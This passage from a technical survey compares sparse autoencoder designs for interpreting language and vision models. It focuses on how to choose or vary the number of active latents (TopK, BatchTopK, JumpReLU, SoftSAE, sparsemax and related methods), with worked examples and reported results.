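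Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Readable descriptions are therefore a poor guide to choosing k, because latents can get them even when the language model has learned nothing.

### An order of checks for a TopK autoencoder

Cheap checks that can rule out a value of k should come before expensive ones. For someone training a TopK autoencoder on a language model, a reasonable order is:

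1. Fix the layer, the dictionary width and the number of training tokens. Centre the activations, and check whether one direction carries most of the variance.
2. Train one autoencoder at each of several widely spaced values, such as k = 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. Count the dead latents in each, since a small k can leave more of them and distort the comparison.
3. Compute the decoder pairwise cosine similarity. The published code includes dead latents, so it is safer to remove them first. Reject values of k on the steep part of the curve, below the bend.
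4. Run sparse probing on the remaining autoencoders, with one latent and with about 16, using concepts close to the intended use. Record missed cases and false alarms separately. Without labelled data, compare the histograms of decoder projections instead.
5. Train two more seeds at the two or three best values, and repeat the probing to see whether the ranking holds. Measure the agreement between runs as well. If two values are otherwise equal, choose the one with higher agreement, but do not use agreement to bring back a k that step 3 rejected.
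6. Train a baseline with a frozen random decoder at the chosen k, and check that the real autoencoder clearly beats it on probing.
7. For any latent whose silence will count as evidence, test it on paraphrases and look at its score on inputs where it should be active. A k that suits the dictionary as a whole can still be too small for an input with unusually many features.

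## Changing k after training

An ordinary TopK autoencoder works best at the k it was trained with, so comparing several values of k normally means training an autoencoder for each one. Training one and changing k afterwards would take less compute, which matters because nobody knows in advance which k gives the most interpretable latents. Raising k after training would also be an easy way to look for overshadowed features. However, the methods that make an autoencoder less dependent on its training k may change what its latents represent.

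### Why an autoencoder fits its training k

Suppose the selected latents leave an error vector e, and a larger k adds one more latent, with activation z and a decoder direction d of length 1. The squared error changes by

$$\lVert e - z d \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot e).$$

The extra latent therefore helps only if z is less than twice d · e. Training adjusts a latent's activation to reduce the reconstruction error only when the latent is in the top k. The score of a latent that misses the cutoff has no effect on the reconstruction loss, so it can be far too high for what the latent would contribute.

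For example, an "elephant" latent might score 0.5 on a sentence about mice because its direction overlaps with the one for mice. This score has no effect while the cutoff is 0.9. If a larger k activates the latent and the remaining error has no component in its direction, the squared error rises by 0.25. ReLU seldom prevents this, because the scores just below the cutoff are usually well above zero on single tokens.

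Lowering k causes a different problem. When the directions of the active latents overlap, their activations are right only in combination, so dropping one latent leaves the others with the wrong activations. The two latents that reconstructed (60, 0) in an earlier example are an extreme case. If the directions were perpendicular, dropping a latent would lose only its own contribution.

### Multi-TopK

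Gao and colleagues tested this dependence in the 2024 preprint of their paper, in a section that the conference version omits. They replaced k in trained autoencoders with a different value, k′. For TopK autoencoders, the reconstruction error fell as k′ rose to the training value and kept falling slightly beyond it. At still higher k′, the error rose substantially, which they describe as a sort of overfitting to k. The language model's predictions worsened less than the reconstruction did.

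The goal was a progressive code, in which adding latents in order of activation steadily improves the reconstruction. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had this property until every positive latent was in use. Training one with a weak penalty and applying TopK afterwards sometimes worked better than using a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity.

For TopK, they added a second reconstruction loss at a larger k:

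$$L = L(k) + \frac{L(4k)}{8}.$$

The Multi-TopK loss adds a second term. With k = 32, this term uses a reconstruction from the 128 highest-scoring latents, so latents ranked 33 to 128 also get a gradient. This was enough to give a progressive code at every k′, but it slightly raised the error at the original k. Training for a single k is therefore better when the k needed is already known.

Better reconstruction at a larger k does not show that the latents have the right directions. The Multi-TopK loss has the same form as the two-k loss that removed mixing in the synthetic data with 20 features, but removing it there required weighting the larger k 20 times as heavily as the smaller one. Multi-TopK weights the larger k only an eighth as heavily as the smaller one, so it may leave most of the mixing in place.

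### Training for every k up to a maximum

Multi-TopK adds a larger k to the loss. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, add smaller ones instead. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, averages the error over every number of latents j up to a maximum K:

$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2,$$

where x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j highest-scoring latents. With K = 128, the top latent appears in all 128 reconstructions, the 100th in 29 and the 128th in only one. The strongest latents therefore have to give a good reconstruction without help from the weaker ones.

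Balagansky and colleagues trained one such autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens. They compared it with TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. The single autoencoder matched or beat all of them in reconstruction at every k up to 128. The extra terms barely increased training time, with each step taking 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an equally optimised TopK. Computing only every eighth term worked just as well.

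They also studied why ordinary autoencoders do badly when k is lowered. A latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th will almost never be active at k = 32. When they lowered k on autoencoders trained at k = 128, the number of latents active on fewer than one token in 100,000 grew faster for TopK and BatchTopK than for HierarchicalTopK. In the TopK autoencoder, the decoder directions of lower-ranked latents overlapped more with those of other active latents. In HierarchicalTopK, this overlap fell with rank, so dropping the weakest latents should disturb the rest less.

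HierarchicalTopK also stayed interpretable at larger k, at least on an automated test in which a language model uses a description of a latent to predict which texts activate it. Ordinary autoencoders trained at k = 128 scored lower than those trained at 32, while HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same at both values. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one dataset and used automated scores instead of human judgement.

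A more serious concern is that the terms with small j reward absorption. In the earlier elephant example, the separate and the absorbing dictionary both reconstruct P + C perfectly with k = 2, so the ordinary TopK loss has no preference. HierarchicalTopK with K = 2 also counts the error with one latent:

| Dictionary | Error with one latent | Error with two latents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for P and C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
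| Absorbing "elephant" latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is now lower for the absorbing dictionary, even though k was large enough for both features. Balagansky and colleagues did not measure absorption, but they found that HierarchicalTopK's latents tended to fire less often and more strongly. Absorption would produce this pattern, though more accurate specialised latents could also show it.

The choice of K = 128 adds to this concern. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a sweep on the same layer of the same model and used decoder cosine similarity to estimate that the right L0 is about 200. If that estimate is roughly right, every term in the hierarchical loss used too few latents. Raising k after training may not help, because the autoencoder's reconstruction advantage stopped at 128, whereas BatchTopK autoencoders kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512.

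Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, train a sparse autoencoder at several values of k at once to interpret CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They sum the reconstruction losses for k at powers of two up to the full number of latents, weighting them either equally or more heavily at small k. They call the result a Matryoshka autoencoder, but it nests the values of k, whereas the Matryoshka autoencoders described earlier nest the dictionary. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, study nested dictionaries, which can shrink after training.

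The headline result from Zaigrajew and colleagues is weak evidence about performance at small values of k. When they removed the selection step at inference, the version that favoured small k left only 0.7% of the variance unexplained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But with 17% of its latents active and eight latents per embedding dimension, it had about 1.4 active latents per dimension, enough to reconstruct almost anything. A version trained only at k = 128 and 256 is a better test, and they report that it still balanced sparsity and reconstruction better than TopK autoencoders trained at either value.

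### Penalising activations before the selection

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) train with a single k and add a penalty on the latents' activations before TopK selection. The vector a contains the activations after ReLU, and z is the same vector after selection. They tested two penalties, each in a separate autoencoder.

The off-support penalty is the sum of the activations that TopK discards:

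$$R_1 = \lVert \mu \odot (a - z) \rVert_1.$$

The ratio penalty divides the sum of all the activations, selected or not, by their Euclidean length:

$$R_2 = \frac{\lVert \mu \odot a \rVert_1}{\lVert \mu \odot a \rVert_2}.$$

Both are averaged over the batch. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and μ is a mask that is 1 for each latent that TopK selected on at least one input in the batch and 0 for all others.

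The square of the ratio is a rough count of active latents. Four equal activations give 4, activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 3, and a single activation gives 1. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so unlike an ordinary L1 penalty, this penalty does not reward shrinking all the activations together. The off-support penalty avoids shrinkage more directly, by leaving out the selected activations. In a comparison at k = 64, an L1 penalty on all the activations damaged reconstruction much more as its weight rose.

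The mask protects latents that are already rarely selected. If TopK doesn't select a latent for any input in the batch, the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient, and a penalty could only push its activations down. When Jacquier and colleagues removed the mask, the number of dead latents increased in most configurations. In the worst case, for CLIP with the off-support penalty and k = 32, it rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192. This comparison used one seed, but the effect is far larger than the variation between seeds elsewhere in the paper.

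The full loss adds λR to the reconstruction loss and the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Training ran for 50 epochs, with no penalty during the first ten. For each configuration, Jacquier and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest interpretability score on validation images without making reconstruction worse. The best values ranged from 0.00008 to 0.001 for the off-support penalty and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for the ratio. Having to choose λ brings back some of the tuning that TopK was meant to remove, although the gains held over a broad range of λ.

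### Monosemanticity at three values of k

Jacquier and colleagues used embeddings from three vision models. CLIP and SigLIP2 link images with text, and the third, a vision transformer (ViT), was trained to classify images. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on ImageNet and on Open Images, a more varied collection, with three seeds per setting.

Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, weighted toward those that activate it strongly. The vision model's own embeddings determine how similar two images are. Each cell below gives the mean score for the ordinary TopK autoencoder, followed by the mean scores with the off-support penalty and with the ratio penalty.

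| Model and dataset | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 / 0.526 / 0.503 | 0.464 / 0.505 / 0.483 | 0.424 / 0.444 / 0.432 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 / 0.445 / 0.425 | 0.386 / 0.424 / 0.401 | 0.360 / 0.393 / 0.368 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 / 0.594 / 0.586 | 0.576 / 0.591 / 0.575 | 0.560 / 0.580 / 0.561 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 / 0.546 / 0.538 | 0.519 / 0.545 / 0.522 | 0.500 / 0.528 / 0.503 |
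| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 / 0.474 / 0.414 | 0.239 / 0.309 / 0.289 | 0.155 / 0.193 / 0.164 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 / 0.290 / 0.265 | 0.129 / 0.217 / 0.195 | 0.091 / 0.151 / 0.120 |

Without a penalty, the score fell in every row as k rose. The drop was largest for the ViT on ImageNet, from 0.346 to 0.239 to 0.155, and slight for SigLIP2. The off-support penalty gave the highest score in all 18 cells. In nine of the twelve cases where k doubled, the autoencoder with this penalty scored higher at the larger k than the one without a penalty did at the smaller k. The ratio penalty helped less and made almost no difference for SigLIP2 on ImageNet.

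Neither penalty meaningfully reduced reconstruction quality. The off-support penalty changed explained variance by at most half a percentage point. The ratio penalty raised it in every configuration, by up to 2.4 points for the ViT at k = 32. The ratio penalty also tended to leave more dead latents, and the off-support penalty fewer.

The baseline could fall even if the latents' directions did not get worse, because at a larger k the average latent is active on more images, and these are likely to be more varied. We can calculate this effect for a second measure, class purity, which is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to the most common class among them. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. At k = 32, the average latent is active on about 195 of the 50,000 images, so at most 26% of them can share a class. The limit falls to 13% at k = 64 and 6.4% at k =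 128. The ViT's measured purities were 24.4%, 12.7% and 6.5%. Firing rates vary between latents, so this close match is partly luck, but the larger number of activating images could by itself explain much of the decline.

The same arithmetic could account for some of the purity gains from the penalties. If a penalty pushed some scores to zero, fewer than k latents would be active on some images, and purity would tend to rise even if the directions stayed the same. Jacquier and colleagues do not report the average number of active latents, so the size of this effect is unknown.

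It is probably not the whole explanation. When training runs with and without the off-support penalty started from the same weights, one ViT latent represented the same concept in both, but its score was 0.865 with the penalty and 0.528 without it. Among highly ranked latents more generally, the concept remained visible even in the weakest activating images with the penalty but faded without it. Most of the gains also persisted when training used one dataset and testing used the other.

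Monosemanticity also does not account for missed cases. If stronger latents push a "dog" latent out of the top k on half of all dog photographs, its score can stay high because the images that still activate it are all of dogs. The score therefore cannot detect overshadowing, and using it to choose k would have meant picking the smallest value tested every time.

### Changing k with the penalties in place

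Jacquier and colleagues then repeated the test of changing k at inference, on autoencoders trained on ImageNet at k = 32, 64 and 128. For CLIP, the results were:

| Autoencoder | Fewer latents than in training | More latents than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Error rises | Error rises |
| Off-support penalty | About the same as ordinary TopK | Error almost flat |
| Ratio penalty | Lower error than ordinary TopK | Error almost flat |

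The differences grew with the training k. The ratio penalty helped when k was lowered because it concentrated the activations in the top few latents. The off-support penalty hardly changed the selected activations, so removing some of them did as much damage as it did without the penalty.

The concentrated activations also carried more information about the image's class. Jacquier and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the strongest activations for each image and averaged its accuracy over every number of activations from 1 to 32. For CLIP at k = 64, the average was 0.601 for ordinary TopK and 0.725 with the ratio penalty. With all 32 activations, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 0.809 and 0.815. The penalty therefore moved information into the strongest latents but added very little overall.

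This concentration carries the same risk of absorption as HierarchicalTopK. On the elephant input, separate latents have two activations of 1 and a ratio of 1.41. The absorbing dictionary has a single activation and a ratio of 1, so it incurs a lower penalty. The class of an image would be easy to read from such a latent, but the general "animal" latent would not activate. Jacquier and colleagues did not test for this.

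The flat error above the training k also has a drawback. In the worked example at the start, latent 3 missed the cutoff although its feature was present. The off-support penalty would push its score towards zero, because it penalizes a present but outranked feature just like interference. If the score reached zero, raising k would do no harm, but it would not recover the feature either, and the weak evidence from a positive score below the cutoff would be lost. The pairwise rank stabilization of Huang and colleagues raises such scores instead.

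Jacquier and colleagues tested only image embeddings, with one vector per image, and no language models. Delisle and Tan ran the closest experiment on language, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, but they did not test changes in k. The mask may also protect fewer latents in a language model. With batches of 2,048 images, a latent that fires on one input in 10,000 would be active in only about a fifth of batches, and the mask would spare it from the penalty in the rest. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most of their experiments. An equally rare latent would fire about 13 times per batch of that size, so the penalty would apply to it in almost every batch.

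## Letting the number of active latents vary

A fixed k hides features on inputs that contain many of them and activates latents for noise on inputs that contain few. Several designs therefore let the number of active latents vary between inputs. These designs still have to limit overall activity, so the researcher either sets that limit through another setting or accepts the number of active latents that training produces. A weak feature can still be hidden, because its latent can fall below a threshold just as it can fall below the k-th score.

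### BatchTopK shares places across a batch

BatchTopK ranks the scores of all n inputs in a batch together and keeps the n × k highest. For example, a batch might contain the input from the first worked example, where x − b was (2.0, 1.2, 0.8), and the simpler input (2.0, 0.1, 0), which has one feature and a little noise. With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores across both inputs.

| | Positive scores | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
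|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 2.0, 1.2 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 |
| Second input | 2.0, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Total squared error | | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The third feature of the first input is now active, in a place that TopK had spent on noise in the second.

Whether a latent stays active now depends on the other inputs in the batch. If the second input had scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the four highest would be 2.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and the first input would again lose its third feature, this time because of an unrelated text. With thousands of inputs in a batch, the cutoff should vary little between batches, so it works much like a fixed threshold.

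Bussmann and colleagues make the threshold explicit after training. They find the smallest positive activation kept in each batch B and average it over many batches:

$$T = \mathbb{E}_B\left[\min\{z_{ij} : z_{ij} > 0\}\right].$$

From then on, a latent is active on an input whenever its score exceeds T. On GPT-2 small, this worked slightly better than ranking scores within each test batch, presumably because a single batch's cutoff is a noisy estimate of T.

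With a fixed threshold T, a strong latent can't displace a weaker one, but a feature whose latent scores below T is missed even when nothing competes with it. If T = 0.8, a feature of strength 0.6 would be missed on an input containing only one other feature, where TopK with k = 2 would have kept it. The threshold misses weak features on every input, which is at least easier to predict than TopK missing them on inputs with many features.

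If inputs contain 34 independent features on average, the number per input has a standard deviation of about 5.8. A perfect dictionary with k fixed at 34 would then drop an average of about 2.3 features per input, or 7% of those present. BatchTopK could keep nearly all of them at the same average L0, provided that they score above the noise.

### How much BatchTopK gains

Bussmann and colleagues compared TopK and BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, training on a billion tokens. With k = 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and did less damage to the model's predictions at every dictionary size they tried, from 4 to 32 times the width of the activations. With 12,288 latents, it also did better at k = 16, 32 and 64.

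They attribute the gain to inputs needing different numbers of latents. A histogram of active latents per token had a small peak near the low end, with about one token in 128. Each text was 128 tokens long, so these were probably the opening tokens, which carry little information. Saving 32 latents on one token in 128 gives each of the others only about a quarter of a latent more on average, so most of the gain must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

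The selection rule also affects what the autoencoder learns. When Bussmann and colleagues applied BatchTopK selection to an autoencoder trained with TopK, or the reverse, it performed poorly. Some conversions can work, however, since Llama Scope converted TopK autoencoders to use a threshold after training.

The gain is smaller in later experiments. *SoftSAE* includes TopK and BatchTopK baselines on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. The two explained the same share of variance at k = 40, 80 and 160, and differed by at most 0.003 at k = 20 and 320. BatchTopK used about 3% to 6% fewer latents than its target, so it was slightly more efficient than these scores suggest.

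On image embeddings from CLIP, BatchTopK explained only 0.002 to 0.003 more of the variance than TopK at matched L0, for every k from 60 to 220. At k = 100, BatchTopK explained 0.912 of the variance and TopK 0.904, but BatchTopK's L0 was 108, and interpolating the TopK results to that L0 gives about 0.910. L0 may have risen above its target because the autoencoders were trained on one image collection and tested on another, and a fixed threshold keeps L0 at k only on data like the training data.

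The researcher still chooses k, but it now sets the average number of active latents per input. Neither set of experiments measured how often a latent was inactive when its feature was present, and this can't be inferred from better reconstruction. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK found almost every feature and BatchTopK found almost none, so letting the number of active latents vary may even make the learned directions worse.

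### Giving each latent its own quota

Ayonrinde developed two related designs at about the same time. One of them, Mutual Choice, uses essentially the same rule as BatchTopK but adds an auxiliary loss for "dying" latents. These still fire, but they are among the quarter of latents that fire least often, and they fire less than 60% as often as a fitted frequency curve predicts.

Feature Choice reverses the ranking. Each latent gets a quota and is active on the tokens in the batch where it scores highest. Equal quotas worked badly, recovering over 10% less of the language model's performance than unequal ones. Ayonrinde therefore copied the frequencies found in existing autoencoders, where the i-th most frequent latent has a quota of

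$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}.$$

For GPT-2 small, α is about 1 and β is about 6.8. The experiments used batches of 1,536 tokens, with an average of 0.8% of latents active per token. With 6,144 latents, the formula gives the most frequent latent about 1,440 tokens per batch, the middle-ranked one three or four, and the rarest about two.

Under this rule, no other latent can displace an "elephant" latent, so overshadowing in the strict sense disappears. Instead, tokens compete for the latent. If its quota is two and five tokens in the batch are about elephants, it misses three of them. If none are, it still activates on the two tokens where it scores highest. Large batches reduce both errors because the number of elephant tokens then varies less relative to the quota.

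Large dictionaries make large batches a necessity. With F latents and an average of k active per token, a batch of B tokens has kB places, so every latent can have one only if

$$B \ge \frac{F}{k}.$$

With 34 million latents and k = 100, that takes 340,000 tokens.

On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both designs preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity. Ayonrinde trained with Mutual Choice first and then fine-tuned with Feature Choice. Feature Choice had no dead latents at 6,000, 16 million or 34 million latents, compared with 7% for TopK at 16 million and 64.7% for an L1 design at 34 million. The comparison is not controlled, because the TopK and L1 figures came from other groups' work on much larger language models. Feature Choice's quota also partly guarantees the absence of dead latents, since it makes a latent fire whether or not it has learned anything useful.

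Users must still choose the average k, and Feature Choice adds two more settings, α and β. Ayonrinde also acknowledges that both designs still treat larger activations as more important, so they can miss a weakly active feature that is crucial in its context. The tests covered reconstruction, predictions, dead latents and automated descriptions, none of which would reveal such a miss.

### JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold

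BatchTopK applies the same T to every latent, although their scores can have very different ranges:

| Latent | Score when its feature is present | Highest false score | Suitable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | about 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A shared threshold of 1 lets through latent 1's false scores, while one of 5 prevents latent 2 from ever activating. In this small example, a shared threshold between 2 and 3 fails for both latents. JumpReLU avoids the problem by learning a separate threshold for each latent.

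Moving a threshold slightly usually does not change the loss, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient computed from scores close to the threshold, and the researcher chooses how close. A penalty on the number of active latents, with weight λ, keeps the thresholds from falling too low.

*Sparse but Wrong* compares JumpReLU with BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. As L0 rose above its best range, JumpReLU's sparse probing performance declined less than BatchTopK's, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute partly to BatchTopK's shared threshold. But the two designs also have different training losses, so the comparison does not isolate the threshold's effect. Fitting a separate threshold to each latent of a trained BatchTopK autoencoder would be a more direct test.

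They also found that JumpReLU tends to settle near the true L0 on synthetic data. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the features are perpendicular, the dictionary is correct, and the penalty is λ for each active latent. Activating the latent for a feature of strength m lowers the squared error by m² and costs λ, so it pays off when

$$m > \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

If every feature has a strength near 1 when present, λ = 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.32 and λ = 0.5 gives 0.71, and both cutoffs keep exactly the features that are present. L0 therefore stays at its true value over a wide range of λ. But TopK with k = 18 selects 18 latents even if only 11 features are present.

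The penalty can also distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. The wrong directions A − 0.2B and B − 0.2A from the earlier example need two active latents to represent A alone, while the correct directions need one, so JumpReLU's loss is λ higher for the wrong directions. However, the penalty also encourages absorption, which reduces the number of active latents too, and the JumpReLU autoencoders in Gemma Scope showed absorption.

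The plateau depends on a clear gap between features and noise. If a language model's activations have a long tail of fainter features, L0 has no natural value, and using JumpReLU means choosing λ instead of k, though λ only controls L0 indirectly.

Huang and colleagues showed with a paraphrase test on a JumpReLU autoencoder that separate thresholds don't make a latent reliable either. One could test whether thresholds reduce overshadowing by plotting the share of missed features against the number present in synthetic data with known features. The share should rise steeply for TopK once that number exceeds k, but stay nearly flat for a fixed threshold, apart from the effect of interference.

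### SoftSAE predicts k from the input

*SoftSAE* (May 2026) keeps the ranking within each input but adds a small network that predicts how many latents that input needs:

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{max} \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathrm{MLP}(x)).$$

The MLP is a neural network with one hidden layer, whose weights start as a copy of the encoder's. The main experiments set k_max to twice the target average, so an autoencoder with a target of 20 can activate at most 40 latents on one input.

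Ordinary TopK gives the small network no gradient, because a tiny change in k̂ selects the same latents. During training, a soft version instead multiplies every activation by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to k̂. This also lets some gradient reach latents near the cutoff. The loss then charges for exceeding the target k on average:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right).$$

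With β = 5, the penalty is about 0.001 when the average is one below the target, 0.14 at the target and 1.0 when it is one above.

Soft selection lets the autoencoder store information in latents with tiny weights, but the hard selection used at test time would remove those latents. To prevent such storage, training on Gemma freezes the small network and switches to hard selection for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps.

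The argument for a separate predictor is that several high scores may all come from one feature. But in the earlier example with 3A + B, predicting k̂ = 1 would exclude B along with the redundant latent. No value of k̂ selects only the two correct latents, because the redundant latent ranks above the one for B.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results in each cell are in the order TopK, BatchTopK, SoftSAE, with Matryoshka added for absorption:

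| Target k | Variance explained | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 / 0.831 / 0.821 | 0.255 / 0.317 / 0.299 / 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.857 / 0.857 / 0.846 | 0.275 / 0.267 / 0.226 / 0.056 |
| 80 | 0.882 / 0.882 / 0.874 | 0.159 / 0.116 / 0.093 / 0.015 |
| 160 | 0.904 / 0.904 / 0.891 | 0.060 / 0.064 / 0.038 / 0.004 |
| 320 | 0.927 / 0.928 / 0.920 | 0.048 / 0.072 / 0.029 / 0.110 |

SoftSAE reconstructed slightly worse than both TopK designs at every k. Its L0 was below the target, which explains much of the gap to TopK at k = 20 but little of it at k = 160. It had less absorption than TopK from k = 40 upwards, while Matryoshka had far less than either until k reached 320. SoftSAE also scored well on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation at some values of k, but Chanin later advised against using either test. Training took about six hours, compared with two and a half for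 the baselines.

The predicted k̂ seems to rise with the complexity of the image. It was low for pictures of a single bird on a plain background and high for crowded scenes or pictures containing text. Covering part of an image with a black rectangle lowered k̂ less than blurring that part or filling it in smoothly, which suggests that the network partly treats sharp artificial edges as content.

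The researcher still sets the average k, k_max, and the details of the soft selection. Inputs with many features get more active latents, which should reveal some overshadowed features, but the experiments did not test whether it does.

### Letting the scores set the threshold

Sparsemax, a function from research on attention, computes a new threshold for each input from its scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, build an autoencoder around it, in which each activation is

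$$z_i = \max(s_i - \tau, 0), \qquad \sum_i z_i = 1.$$

The second condition determines τ. If the scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, then τ = 0.4 and the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. More latents are active when the top scores are close together, and only one is active when the highest score is far above the rest. There is no k to set, and the training loss is reconstruction error with no added penalty.

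Strong latents can still keep weak ones inactive. No activation can exceed 1, so τ is never more than 1 below the highest score, and any latent that scores at least 1 below the highest is inactive. With scores of 3 for A and 1 for B, only A's latent is active, even though sparsemax doesn't limit the number of active latents. Adding the redundant latent, which scores 2.7, gives τ = 2.35, and sparsemax selects the same wrong pair as TopK with k = 2.

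Sparsity therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 by five leaves one active latent instead of two. Training sets this scale through the weights that produce the scores, so the researcher does not have to choose a level of sparsity. But the loss does not reward having few active latents, and low reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right L0.

Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with a billion tokens, using k = 32 for the TopK designs. They report these normalised errors on held-out web text:

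| Latents | TopK | BatchTopK | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 6,144 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 12,288 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| 24,576 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax has the lowest error in every row, but the paper reports no L0 for these runs. If Sparsemax activated many more than 32 latents, we would expect its error to be lower. The baselines also look unreliable, since TopK's error quadruples when the dictionary doubles from 3,072 to 6,144 latents, then falls by five-sixths when the dictionary doubles again.

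The image experiments are more informative. One test on CLIP, with 49,152 latents, kept only the latents that fired most often for each class and measured how well CLIP still classified ImageNet photographs. With ten latents per class, accuracy was 42.1% for sparsemax, 32.6% for TopK and 27.8% for BatchTopK. The sparsemax autoencoder also shares one set of concept vectors between encoding and decoding, so the selection rule might not explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison, adding only sparsemax to a standard ReLU autoencoder raised accuracy from 22.2% to 39.7%, so sparsemax probably accounts for most of the gain over ReLU.

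Sparsemax activated an average of 24 latents per ImageNet sample, and Wang and colleagues propose using that number as k in other designs. On the food-photo dataset Food101, changing k from 32 to 24 improved BatchTopK in all five of their tests. TopK improved with 5, 10 or 50 latents per class but got worse with one latent (from 8.6% to 1.0%) and with the whole dictionary (from 55.0% to 47.7%). A k of 24 was therefore often better than 32, but testing two values on one dataset cannot show that 24 is the right number.

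Lee and others (2025) instead use the length of the input to decide when to stop selecting latents. When directions are perpendicular, the squared activations of all the features present add up to the squared length of the centred input, so one can select latents in order of score until their squared activations reach that total. This works on (2.0, 1.2, 0.8), whose squared length is 6.08. The first two latents account for 5.44, so the third is selected too. On 3A + B, the squared length is 10 and the first latent accounts for 9, but the redundant latent comes next and brings the total to 16.3. B is left out whether selection stops before or after that step. This method removes the need to choose the number of active latents, but it counts a feature twice whenever two latents respond to it.

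### Controlling how often each latent fires

Group Bias Adaptation, which Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, introduced, drops the ranking altogether. Each latent is active when its own score, including an offset b_i, is high enough. Training adjusts the offsets to control how often latents fire:

1. Divide the latents into groups, each with a target firing rate. The default is ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1% in equal ratios.
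2. Train the directions by gradient descent on the reconstruction error, leaving the offsets alone.
3. Every 50 steps, measure how often each latent has fired and its highest recent score, r_i.
4. If a latent fires more often than its target, lower its offset by a small fraction of r_i, but never below −1.
5. If it has almost never fired (less than once in a million inputs), raise its offset by a small fraction of the group's average highest score, but never above 0.

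A latent's offset stays the same if the latent fires less often than its target but more than once in a million inputs, so the targets are upper limits. With about 66,000 latents, the default targets would allow roughly 1,600 active latents per input. Chen and colleagues used TopK with k = 300 as the closest match in reconstruction, and the two designs had similar error at equal sparsity, so the actual number was probably nearer 300.

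The experiments used three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100 million training tokens of computer code or Wikipedia text. At equal sparsity, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than L1. It also beat a version with a single group, which supports having different targets for common and rare features.

Training runs of the new method agreed with one another more than TopK runs did. Chen and colleagues took the 0.3% or 0.05% of latents with the strongest or most distinctive activations and counted how many had a close match in both of two other runs. TopK had the lowest agreement overall. L1 had higher agreement than the new method in three of the four comparisons, and the test leaves out at least 99.7% of the dictionary.

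Chen and colleagues call the method nearly tuning-free because its results changed little once the highest target was large enough and there were at least ten groups. This makes it more practical than sweeping k from 50 to 600. But they show only that different settings fall close to TopK's curve of error against sparsity, and a point on that curve can have the wrong L0, even if L0 is stable across settings. A researcher who suspects that L0 is too low has no direct way to raise it.

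The method comes with a proof that training a simplified version recovers every feature. With high probability, for each feature, some latent's direction becomes almost parallel to it within a fixed number of steps. The simplified version has one group, a fixed offset and random Gaussian feature directions. It also makes the autoencoder's output so small that each latent learns independently of the others, which removes both competition and the useful tendency of latents not to learn features that others have already learned.

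Features must also rarely occur together. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features (6.25% for 256 features). In an experiment with 256 features, 48 dimensions and three features per input, recovery fell sharply as the share approached this limit. "Elephant" and "animal" violate the condition because every input that contains "elephant" also contains "animal". The theorem therefore does not cover the correlated features that cause most mixing and absorption.

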